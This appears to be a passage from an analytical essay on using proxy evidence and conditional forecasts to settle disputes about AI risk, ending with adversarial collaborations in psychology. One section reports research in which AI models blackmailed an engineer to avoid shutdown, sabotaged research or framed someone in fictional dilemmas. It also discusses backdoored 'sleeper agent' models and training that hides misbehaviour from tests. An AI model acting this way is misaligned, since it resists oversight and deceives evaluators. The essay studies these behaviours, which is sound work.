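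Researchers also use model organisms to evaluate tools for finding flaws in a model's inner workings. The target question is whether the tools would find a flaw that nobody knew about. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as treating false claims about baking cakes as true or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily the tools found a quirk still depended heavily on the training method. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. Good results on the usual model organisms may therefore make the tools look better than they are.

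A test on a model organism can also make an inspection tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw often damages the rest of the model. In one published set, the models' scores for ordinary conversation had dropped to 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. The logit lens, a common inspection tool, worked better on models with less damage. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model organism shows the flaw, keeps its general abilities and otherwise produces natural output. These checks are sensible, but they compare the model organism with an ordinary model, and nobody can yet compare it with a model that has a dangerous aim of its own.

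### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The decisive test of whether AI could help someone without training make a biological weapon would be a crime, so developers and researchers ask models questions about biology instead. Using these questions as a stand-in assumes that a model's good answers would help someone succeed in a laboratory. Two studies from early 2026 offer a rare chance to examine this assumption directly.

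In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions on a computer after being randomly assigned either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar randomized comparison with 153 novices, but in a real laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions. The main tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which are steps in a procedure that models building a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

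The large gain on the computer tests had disappeared, at least by this measure. But so few people finished that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI got further on average, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

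The laboratory trial is a better proxy than a written test, but still a proxy. The participants were mostly undergraduates working alone for eight weeks, and a determined group might have more time and skill. The models were from mid-2025 and often gave wrong answers on the DNA task. Newer models are much more capable, so the trial is weak evidence that they would help as little. Applying its result to a terrorist group today therefore requires several assumptions to be true. If there are three and each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 51%.

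### The length of tasks

There is also a popular proxy for Ana and Ben's original question of whether AI systems could greatly speed up AI research on a fixed stock of chips. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a system's *50% time horizon*, which is the time a human would need for software tasks that the system completes half the time. This does not measure how long the system can work by itself. The horizon has grown exponentially, and people extend the trend to estimate when AI will be able to do projects that take a person months.

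This assumes that multiplying the human time by ten makes a task harder by the same amount anywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes, so an increase from 3 minutes to 30 added much less difficulty than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. This gives some support for applying the trend to longer tasks, but only up to the length of the longest tasks tested.

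Projections often go much further. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, then extends the trend to tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, or a working year. That is 125 times the longest horizon used to fit the line. The paper describes its dates as what would happen if the trend continued, but whether it will continue is in doubt.

Success rates on short and long tasks also do not show how failures build up during a long task. People can infer that only if the start of a long task resembles a short task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) found that this assumption failed in a controlled experiment, though with only two models and one simple family of tasks. Applying the trend outside software requires more assumptions, which *BRIDGE* (2026) describes as increasingly fragile when tasks are varied and open-ended.

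Ben's strongest reason for doubt is that the horizon does not measure what he and Ana disagree about. An AI system could complete year-long software projects and still have to wait for chips, so even a very long horizon would leave much of their question unanswered.

### When developers train on the test

A proxy can stop being informative because people try to improve the score on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic. The company's researchers had found that AI models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They measured this with three scenarios, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's models, misbehaved 22% of the time.

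The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI did the right thing. This cut the rate to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and almost three times as much of this data brought it down to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

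Suppose a model with a broad flaw would pass the original test 30% of the time and a sound model would pass 95% of the time. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a flaw should lower that to 3.4% after a pass. If developers then train on similar cases until both kinds of model pass 99% of the time, a pass leaves the estimate at 10%. The training, like the heart drugs in CAST, improved the measurement without improving what it was meant to represent.

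Training can also improve both the test score and the underlying behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained another version of the model to give people thoughtful advice about their ethical dilemmas, whereas in the test the AI itself faced the dilemma. This training reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as the best direct training did, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the audits. Its improved test score was better evidence of its underlying behaviour because it had not practised on cases like those in the test.

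Even so, models that behave equally well in training can have different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values they should have, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models applied different values in new situations. The audits could also lose their usefulness if developers keep choosing the training methods that score best on them.

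### What makes a proxy more useful

Several proxies are better than one if their links can fail independently. Ben starts at 10% and is 50% confident in the link. One positive result raises his estimate to 21%, and a second from a different proxy with an independent link raises it to 38%. But if both proxies depend on the same link, and its failure would affect both in the same way, the second result raises his estimate only to 22%.

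Repeating *Sleeper Agents* in another laboratory with a different planted habit would therefore add less evidence than it seems to. The blackmail scenarios are more useful as a second source of evidence, because nobody planted that behaviour. But the situations are fictional, and Kutasov and colleagues think the model may have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. The two experiments have different weaknesses, but both use present-day models, so both could be poor guides to more advanced systems if those systems work differently.

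Trends across model sizes can help with this shared weakness. If a planted habit becomes harder to remove as models grow, it is less plausible that the problem will disappear in larger ones. *Sleeper Agents* reported that the habit was most persistent in the largest models it tested. The Llama experiments gave weak evidence for the opposite, while other attempts with small models matched the original result. The original paper also varied model size for only one of its safety training methods. The trend is still too uncertain to support a claim about much larger systems, and even a clearer trend would support one only on the assumption that it continues.

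A proxy is also more useful when people make their predictions before seeing the result, because they then have less freedom to choose the interpretation that suits them. Hong and colleagues registered in advance that their main measure would be whether participants completed all three core tasks. Among the people who attended at least 35 sessions, those with AI were significantly more successful at growing cells (80% compared with 63%). Without the registration, the researchers could have made this their main finding and reported that AI helps novices in the laboratory.

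Predictions can also test the link. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits the time-horizon trend to older models only and compares its predictions with the results of later ones. This check is useful but weaker than a prediction published before the later results existed. The researchers who repeated *Sleeper Agents* made the stronger kind of prediction when they said that pirate training would also remove the habit from Anthropic's original models, which anyone with access to those models could check. If the prediction failed, it would show that results from one company's models do not reliably carry over to another's. That would be a reason to trust such results less as evidence about systems that nobody has built.

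## Forecasts made conditional on nearer events

When researchers have no suitable stand-in to observe now, they can ask people which later observations would change their minds. Someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction by 2100 cannot check that belief today, but they can say which events before 2030 would make them more worried, and by how much. Their answer is a *conditional forecast*, the probability of one event if another event happens. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has used conditional forecasts to look for cruxes about AI and to measure how good each crux is.

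### Linking a distant question to a nearer one

The method starts with an *ultimate question*, U, and a possible crux, C, that people will be able to answer sooner. A forecaster estimates four probabilities: P(U), P(C), P(U | C) and P(U | not C). Suppose they are 20%, 35%, 28% and 15.7%. These fit together, because a belief has to equal the weighted average of the beliefs that might replace it:

35% × 28% + 65% × 15.7% = 20%

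Any three of the numbers determine the fourth, so asking for all four helps catch mistakes. Suppose the forecaster had said that C would raise the risk to 60%. The chance of C and U both happening would then be 21% (35% × 60%), which is more than the 20% they gave U in total. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, found that forecasters often struggled at first to avoid such contradictions. Their survey checked each answer and prompted people to revise any that were inconsistent.

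### Measuring informativeness

Forecasters can name dozens of possible cruxes, so FRI ranks them by *informativeness*, which is how far a person expects the answer to move their belief in either direction. A crux scores well if it has a reasonable chance of changing the forecast a lot, so an alarming event that almost certainly won't happen scores badly.

FRI measures each change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence of a new probability p from an old probability q is

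KL(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This formula comes from a common way of scoring forecasts, in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. KL(p, q) is the average improvement in that score from switching from q to p, if p is right. Informativeness is the average of this over the two possible answers:

informativeness = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

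In the example, a yes would move the forecast from 20% to 28%, a divergence of 0.0080 with base-10 logarithms. A no would move it to 15.7%, a divergence of 0.0027. Weighting the two divergences by 35% and 65% gives 0.0045.

That number means little by itself, so FRI divides it by the score of a perfect crux, which would reveal the answer to U. For someone at 20%, the maximum is 0.217:

maximum = −[20% × log(20%) + 80% × log(80%)] = 0.217

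The crux therefore achieves 2.08% of the maximum. Despite this low share, the answer could reverse a decision if the threshold for acting lay between 15.7% and 28%.

The essay *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends scoring contradictory answers as they stand instead of correcting them. It describes a forecaster who starts with a rough guess of 10% for U, thinks about a related event, and works out that their own estimates imply 13%. Thinking about the crux has improved the forecast before anything has happened, and the essay argues that a question that changes someone's mind must be informative. This confuses thinking about a question with learning its answer. Suppose the forecaster leaves P(U) at 10% and gives U a 13% chance whether or not the event happens. They would learn nothing about U from the answer, yet the formula would give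 the question 1.4% of the maximum, which would have put it fifth out of 23 in FRI's first test of the method.

### Whether an answer would bring two people together

A crux can be informative for two people and still leave them as far apart as before. FRI's second measure, the *value of discrimination* (VOD), is how much an answer is expected to narrow the gap between them. If their probabilities for U are a and b, the size of their disagreement is

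disagreement = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

The disagreement between two people is measured as the sum of what each would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right. VOD is their disagreement now minus their expected disagreement once the question about the nearer event is answered. It is positive if the answer is expected to bring their views closer together and negative if it is expected to move them further apart.

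*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) illustrates this with two invented people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and whether AI will cause "doom".

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 99% | 1% |
| Doom | 60% | 1% |
| Doom if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
| Doom if it does not | 60% | 0.4% |

Their disagreement is 1.28 today. It will fall to zero if AGI arrives, because both will then put the chance of doom at 60%, and rise to about 1.5 if AGI does not arrive. Averaging these outcomes requires a single probability that AGI arrives, which the formula derives from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Alice's odds are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the mean is even odds, or 50%. The expected disagreement is then a little under 0.8, and the VOD is just over 0.5, about 40% of the original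 disagreement.

Neither Alice nor Bob believes the 50% figure, however. Alice is almost certain that AGI will arrive and that Bob will come round to her view, while Bob is almost certain that it will not arrive and that they will end up disagreeing slightly more. If Bob's probability replaced the 50% compromise, the VOD would be negative. A high VOD therefore does not mean that either person expects the question to resolve their dispute.

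Also, only Bob would change his mind. Alice gives the same 60% in both cases, so the question is uninformative for her, while its informativeness for Bob is about 40% of the maximum. It is therefore not a shared crux in Sabien's sense, which has to be able to change both people's minds. Rosenberg and colleagues used both measures to rank cruxes in a study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. They reported the measures side by side, which helps show whose views would change.

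### The first test of the method

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviews with experts could produce better cruxes than the AI questions already popular on forecasting websites. They used *conditional trees*, diagrams in which each event changes the likelihood of later events and of the ultimate question. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they worked with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts.

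Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the researchers defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The interviewee then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would raise this probability substantially. Most interviewees did this for three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the best questions, and a separate team wrote precise criteria for deciding the answers.

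This produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk of extinction below 1%, spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these estimates to help choose a shortlist, and the same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Most of them also rated popular questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The final comparison covered 13 questions from the interviews and 10 from the websites.

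Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every website question. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions (p = .025, so a gap this large would be unusual if there were no real difference). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but chance could more easily explain that gap (p = .10).

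The questions resolving by 2030 scored low, averaging about 1.2% of the maximum if they came from interviews and 0.1% if they came from websites. The highest score for any date was 6.3%, for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and governments failing to respond effectively. The highest for 2030 was 3.6%, for a question about AI systems cutting many people off from their money, the vote, free movement, the internet, housing or jobs. That score depended heavily on one forecaster who considered the question very informative, and every question had at least one forecaster who would learn little or nothing from it.

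Selection may explain part of the difference. The researchers chose most of the interview questions partly because they seemed informative, and the website questions because they were popular. As a check, they included two interview questions picked at random from the lower half of the initial rankings. These scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the website questions. However, the shortlisting was not very reliable, since the researchers at first eliminated the question that eventually came top. A fairer comparison would put a large set of website questions through the same selection process. McCaslin and colleagues also acknowledge that the websites were not trying to find cruxes about extinction.

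The researchers also surveyed 11 experts who were concerned about AI. On average, these experts put the risk of extinction at 16.8%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. Each expert rated only a few questions, and they found quite different ones informative.

| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters (% of maximum) | Concerned experts (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or movement | 2030 | 3.55 | 1.26 |
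| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37 | 0.18 |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59 | 3.00 |
| AI matches human intelligence (from a website) | 2050 | 0.14 | 4.19 |
| High investment in AI, poor signs on safety | 2070 | 0.54 | 10.19 |
| No AGI that meets tests of being aligned with human intentions | 2070 | 0.37 | 14.71 |

The experts' third-highest-scoring question came from a website, so the advantage of the interview questions may not hold for people who are already worried. The experts also found later questions far more informative, at 5.9% of the maximum on average, compared with 0.6% for those resolving by 2030. Events closer to the outcome usually reveal more about it, but governments need answers while they still have time to act, which limits how much the method can help them.

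All the superforecasters were sceptics and all the experts were concerned, so the study cannot show whether the two groups chose different questions because of their forecasting skill, their training or their views on AI. With so few participants, some of the differences may also be noise. More fundamentally, every score is a participant's prediction of their own reaction, and people may not react as they predict. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved. The study also did not test whether finding better questions changed anyone's opinion about AI or any decision.

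The researchers planned to post some of the questions on two forecasting websites and proposed repeating the study with more people and on other subjects. FRI also ran a version with baseball games, where the answers arrive quickly. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a small test at a 2023 forecasting conference, using a question about same-sex marriage in 2050. Half the room wrote cruxes and the other half judged them, along with some written by a version of the language model GPT-3.5 trained for the task. The judges, who did not know which cruxes were the model's, rated those as more informative on average. The result was encouraging for anyone hoping to replace hour-long interviews, but the ratings measured only what people thought would change their minds.

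### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

Readers who mistake a conditional forecast for a causal claim can draw the opposite of the intended conclusion. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance of clear warning signs, such as serious AI accidents, in the next few years. She expects governments to be much more likely to pass her licensing law if these signs appear, and she thinks the law would reduce the risk of catastrophe whether or not they do.

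| | Warning signs (30%) | No warning signs (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 30% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without it | 40% | 10% |

If a survey asked Ana for her forecast, the right answer would be 24% conditional on the law passing and 13% conditional on it not passing. The first figure is higher because the law's passage would mainly be evidence that the warning signs had appeared, not because she thinks the law is dangerous. Her estimate would be 12.5% if a government imposed the law whether or not there were any signs, and 19% if it refused in all circumstances.

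The 24% and 13% are *evidential* conditionals, or what a person would believe after learning that something had happened. The 12.5% and 19% are *causal* conditionals, or what they would expect if someone made it happen. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal and did not ask interviewees whether they were. Such links can identify warning signs, as a falling barometer warns of a storm without causing it, but they are not suitable for choosing policies. FRI treats the effects of policies as a separate task, in which forecasters estimate how much each policy would reduce the risk. For that task, researchers should tell forecasters why the policy was adopted, or ask them to imagine that a government adopted it for reasons unrelated to the danger.

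Very low probabilities also make cruxes hard to score. Someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance can consistently see at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning something that raises it to 0.1%, because their possible later estimates must average out to their current one. Almost any crux will therefore have a tiny raw score for them. Dividing by the maximum makes their scores comparable with other people's, but it can also make a practically irrelevant question look important.

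Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.25%, the superforecasters' average, and sees a 2% chance of an event that would multiply the risk by 13.4. The crux would achieve about 7% of the maximum, more than any question the superforecasters rated, but the event would raise the forecaster's estimate only to 3.4%. If a safeguard were worth buying only when the risk was above 5%, the forecaster would decline it whether or not the event happened. The threshold for preventing extinction may well be far lower than 5%, but then the initial estimate of 0.25% might already be above it. The percentage of the maximum helps people compare questions, but they still have to check separately whether the answer would affect what they do.

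Two people can also answer the same conditional question differently because they imagine different events. The top-scoring question for 2030 would resolve yes if AI systems in one country froze the assets of 1% of the population for over a year, or kept 5% of voters from taking part in a national election, among other possibilities. One forecaster might picture an AI seizing control of a government, while another pictures badly designed fraud-detection software that officials are slow to fix. They would report very different risks of extinction if the question resolved yes, even if they agreed about what each event would mean.

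This problem remains even though the criteria are already precise. Splitting the question by cause and asking forecasters to describe what they have in mind would help. *The promise of conditional forecasting* argues that people often organise a subject around different basic concepts, so two cruxes that one person considers separate may be nearly the same question to someone else. It recommends letting each person build their own tree and having others fill in the probabilities. This takes more time than a shared survey, but it can show whether two people disagree about how likely an event is, what it would mean, or which events are worth considering.

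### Rewarding honesty when the answer comes too late

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, which gives people a reason to think carefully and say what they believe. This cannot work for extinction by 2100, because the answer comes too late and nobody who correctly predicted extinction could collect the reward. And if the condition C never happens, nobody finds out whether the conditional forecast P(U | C) was a good estimate.

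Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring* in 2021 as a way to reward forecasters without knowing the outcome. Organisers put forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's typical answer. If Ana expects the other group to study the evidence carefully, her best guess at their answer may be close to her own honest estimate. The organisers can pay her as soon as both groups have finished, even if the forecast's condition is never met.

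The weakness is that people with unusual opinions have a reason to hide them. If Ben thinks the risk is 5% but expects the other group to say 20%, he does best by also saying 20%. This may be acceptable when most people have similar information and an unusual answer is probably a mistake. But in a dispute between two camps, the result depends on which camp each forecaster expects to find in the other group.

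Organisers can also have a panel of experts vote on the answer later. Rosenberg and colleagues used panels for questions too vague to settle by measurement. One question was whether the problem of aligning AI would have a theoretical solution by 2030, as decided by experts chosen by the concerned group. A sceptic might expect researchers to find a solution and still doubt that this panel would accept it. For a question about US regulation, Rosenberg and colleagues planned to have a panel nominated equally by both sides settle any ambiguity, which reduces this problem, although forecasters are still predicting what the panel will say.

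FRI had to correct a published result because of this difference. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts and others, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. It asked participants what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the closest match to reality. FRI originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

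*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how much the predicted share can differ from the forecaster's own probability. In an example adapted from titotal's, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. LEAP scored answers by their squared error, so the expert's best answer is 36% rather than 23%. If LEAP had used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%.

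FRI changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question itself because a vote gives them something to score. They added that even someone who will always vote "rapid" may know something useful about how their colleagues will vote. titotal accepted that scoring has value and that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report, but replied that readers cannot separate an expert's view of AI from their view of the panel when given only one number. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The new wording describes what FRI asked, but nobody knows how many participants answered a different question. titotal suggests asking people directly for their own probability, then asking a separate question about the panel that FRI can score. This seems clearly better, since it adds only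 one question and keeps the benefits of both approaches.

### Asking language models for cruxes

McCaslin and colleagues needed a lot of skilled labour for their study's interviews, question-writing and forecasts, and they suggested that language models might do some of this work more cheaply. Two studies from 2026 tested whether models can identify cruxes, though each used the word in a different sense.

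*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict what their own forecasts depend on. A model reasons differently each time it forecasts the same event. The researchers counted a question as a crux if these forecasts disagreed about it and a different answer might have changed the conclusion. They collected nine forecasts for each of 59 American college basketball games and about 30 for each of 15 events from Metaculus. They asked a model in advance what the forecasts would disagree about, then had a model compare pairs of finished forecasts to find the actual disagreements.

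For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws might be a crux. One actual disagreement was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. To measure the overlap across all the games, the researchers pooled the predicted and actual cruxes, grouped those that meant nearly the same thing, and counted the groups that contained both kinds. They then shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" at random to see how much overlap to expect if both lists were drawn from the same pool.

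| | Actual overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

An overlap below the shuffled figure means that the two lists contained systematically different kinds of question, not that the models did worse than someone guessing cruxes at random. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, the gap for the basketball games shrank by about a third. The gap also appeared with three other families of models. Cruxes taken from one finished forecast came much closer to the actual ones than predictions made in advance, though they still missed many in the basketball games.

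These results are a good reason not to rely on a model's own list of what would change its forecast, but they do not show that the listed questions are unimportant. Reber and colleagues counted missing a trivial crux the same as missing a decisive one. Their method also cannot find a mistaken assumption that all the forecasts share, because the forecasts do not differ on it. Small models made the predictions in the basketball tests, and the model that made them for the Metaculus events did not have the search results that the forecasts used.

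*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change other people's beliefs. The researchers took 293 questions from Polymarket, a betting website whose prices serve as probabilities for world events. Eight models each received recent news articles and wrote one crux per question, and each crux had to resolve within a 30-day window. Another model found each crux's answer and when it became known. The researchers then calculated the KL divergence between the market question's average price in the 24 hours before that moment and the 24 hours after.

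This avoids relying on what people say would change their minds. It also avoids estimating P(C), or what the market would have done if the answer had been different. The researchers see only one of the two possible answers to each crux, but over many cruxes likely answers turn up more often than unlikely ones, so the average observed change estimates the expected change. The estimate is valid only if today's price equals the average of the prices that might follow, which is the averaging rule for beliefs applied to a market. Dai and colleagues checked this for 2,088 crux resolutions and found that it held closely.

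| | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| Other five models | 0.009 to 0.012 |
| Moment chosen at random | 0.007 |
| Best moment, chosen with hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the top three models did significantly better than picking a moment at random. The scores use base-2 logarithms, so they are about 3.3 times as large as FRI's base-10 ones. After conversion, the best model scored 0.0048, almost the same score as the crux in the first example, which would move a forecaster from 20% to either 28% or 15.7%. The hindsight figure is not a realistic target, because some of the largest price movements came from noise or unpredictable events.

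The scores rose with the models' general ability (a correlation of 0.90), so newer models would probably do better. Dai and colleagues could not include the newest ones because the questions might have been in their training data. When the researchers told three separate models how Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes had turned out, those models' average Brier score on the original questions, a measure of error, fell from 0.198 to 0.176.

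Small differences in wording greatly affected a crux's score. One Polymarket question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. When the police arrested two people on 25 October, the market moved sharply, and the first crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and the second crux scored 0.002 bits. Someone choosing warning signs for AI risk should likewise prefer the earliest event that would reveal the relevant information, because later confirmation may add very little.

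The same test would be difficult to run on the questions that McCaslin and colleagues studied. Other news can move a price on the day a crux resolves, and this error averages out only over many questions. Extinction by 2100 is one question, and a market on it would be unreliable for the same reason that ordinary rewards are. Researchers could instead ask a fixed group for its forecast shortly before and after each crux resolves, which would at least show whether people changed their minds as much as they had predicted.

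## Adversarial collaborations in science and their effect on views

People do not always react to evidence as they predicted. Psychologists and neuroscientists have seen this for themselves, because they can test many of their disputes with experiments. Some have seen it through an *adversarial collaboration*, a study that people with opposing views design together and agree in advance to treat as a fair test.

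### How the method works

The opponents first agree on exactly what they dispute. They then design an experiment together, and each side writes down the result it expects. A neutral person, usually called an arbiter, settles arguments about the design and keeps the records. Neutral researchers may also collect and analyse the data. Finally, the opponents publish the results together, often with separate comments from each side.

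In an ordinary scientific debate, one side publishes a critique, the other replies, and the critic responds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who did most to promote adversarial collaboration as an alternative, called this "angry science". In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he complained that critics usually attack the weakest argument in a caricature of their opponent's position. Replicating an experiment shows whether the result recurs, but does not help two people who disagree about what the result means. Peer reviewers usually see a study after the researchers have collected the data, when it is too late to change the design.

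Designing experiments with an opponent matters because researchers tend to choose experiments they expect to support their own views. Such an experiment can have a likelihood ratio close to 1 if the expected result would appear under the chosen conditions even if the theory were wrong. An opponent will push for experiments that could show the theory is wrong.

### Goal setting

The first published adversarial collaboration in psychology was apparently a 1988 study by Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke. Latham had found that people perform about as well when someone assigns them a goal as when they help to set it. Erez had found that helping to set the goal made a difference. Locke mediated between them.

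*It Was Science at Its Best*, an article from SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists, describes how Latham and Erez studied each other's experiments and listed five differences that might explain their conflicting results. For example, Erez's participants had discussed goals in groups and lived in Israel, while Latham's lived in North America. They discovered another difference only by talking, because their published papers left it out. Latham's experimenters thanked people for taking part and told them the goal was difficult but attainable, while Erez's only told participants what score to reach.

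Latham and Erez designed two experiments each, and research assistants ran them. Assigned goals worked as well as jointly set ones when the experimenter presented them supportively, an approach they called "tell and sell". Most of the other differences either had little effect or affected people's commitment to the goal but not their performance.

Some disagreements remained, and all three researchers added their own comments to the paper. Latham called the work "science at its best", Erez thought the method was as important as the result, and Locke was struck by how many procedures could differ between researchers supposedly studying the same thing. The collaboration succeeded partly because neither side had to disown its earlier findings, since the two had been getting different results from different instructions.

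### The conjunction effect

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had asked people about Linda, an invented woman who sounds like a political activist. Many people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction effect*. Ralph Hertwig argued that it would disappear if researchers asked how many out of 100 such women were in each group. He also thought some people misread "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone who was either a bank teller or a feminist.

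Hertwig and Kahneman tested several wordings, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the three published the results in 2001. Asking for numbers did not by itself eliminate the mistake. But when the researchers also removed the unrelated questions surrounding the important ones, the mistake disappeared with Hertwig's proposed wordings. Hertwig and Kahneman interpreted this result differently.

Kahneman recalled that his project with Hertwig took a long time and was sometimes unpleasant, because they both wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other. They ended on cordial terms. Under their published guidelines, both sides should accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another experiment after seeing the results. This is realistic about how people behave, but it makes the first study less decisive, because someone who can ask for another experiment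 has little reason to concede.

Kahneman took part in three experimental collaborations, and both sides made wrong predictions in all of them. In one, he claimed that when old people regret things they failed to do, the feeling is wistful and not intense. It turned out to be mostly wistful but sometimes intense. He was disappointed by such messy results at first, but came to think they were useful because they exposed weaknesses in both theories.

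### Working memory

Working memory is the small amount of information that people keep in mind while using it. In Robert Logie's theory, it has several specialised parts, so remembering letters should not interfere much with doing arithmetic. In Nelson Cowan's theory, both tasks draw on the same limited attention, so doing them together should make performance worse. Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos hold that people switch their attention rapidly between the two. In *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, Logie explains that Cowan joined the collaboration as a third party. Cowan was another theorist rather than a neutral arbiter, and his assumptions did not fit some of the existing data.

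*Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reported four of the group's experiments, in which people remembered letters, checked sums, or did both. Their memory was consistently worse when they did both, which counted against a strict separation between the tasks. But their arithmetic suffered little or not at all, which was hard to reconcile with theories based on shared attention. Each theory predicted only some of the results.

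In a 2020 article on the project, *How do scientific views change?*, Cowan, Logie and their colleagues concluded that such a collaboration will not usually make senior researchers abandon their theories. They found that it does lead them to adopt more similar versions, because they all have to explain the same results. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, a 2024 review, credits the method with making researchers study one another's models in depth. The review also argues that most rival theories share the core features of the model it defends and differ mainly in detail and emphasis. If so, the theories may have been more similar from the start than their supporters thought, and some of the apparent convergence may not be a change of mind.

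### Consciousness

The Cogitate consortium ran a much larger test of two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and others, holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts the information widely. Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi and others, holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and places it mainly at the back of the brain.

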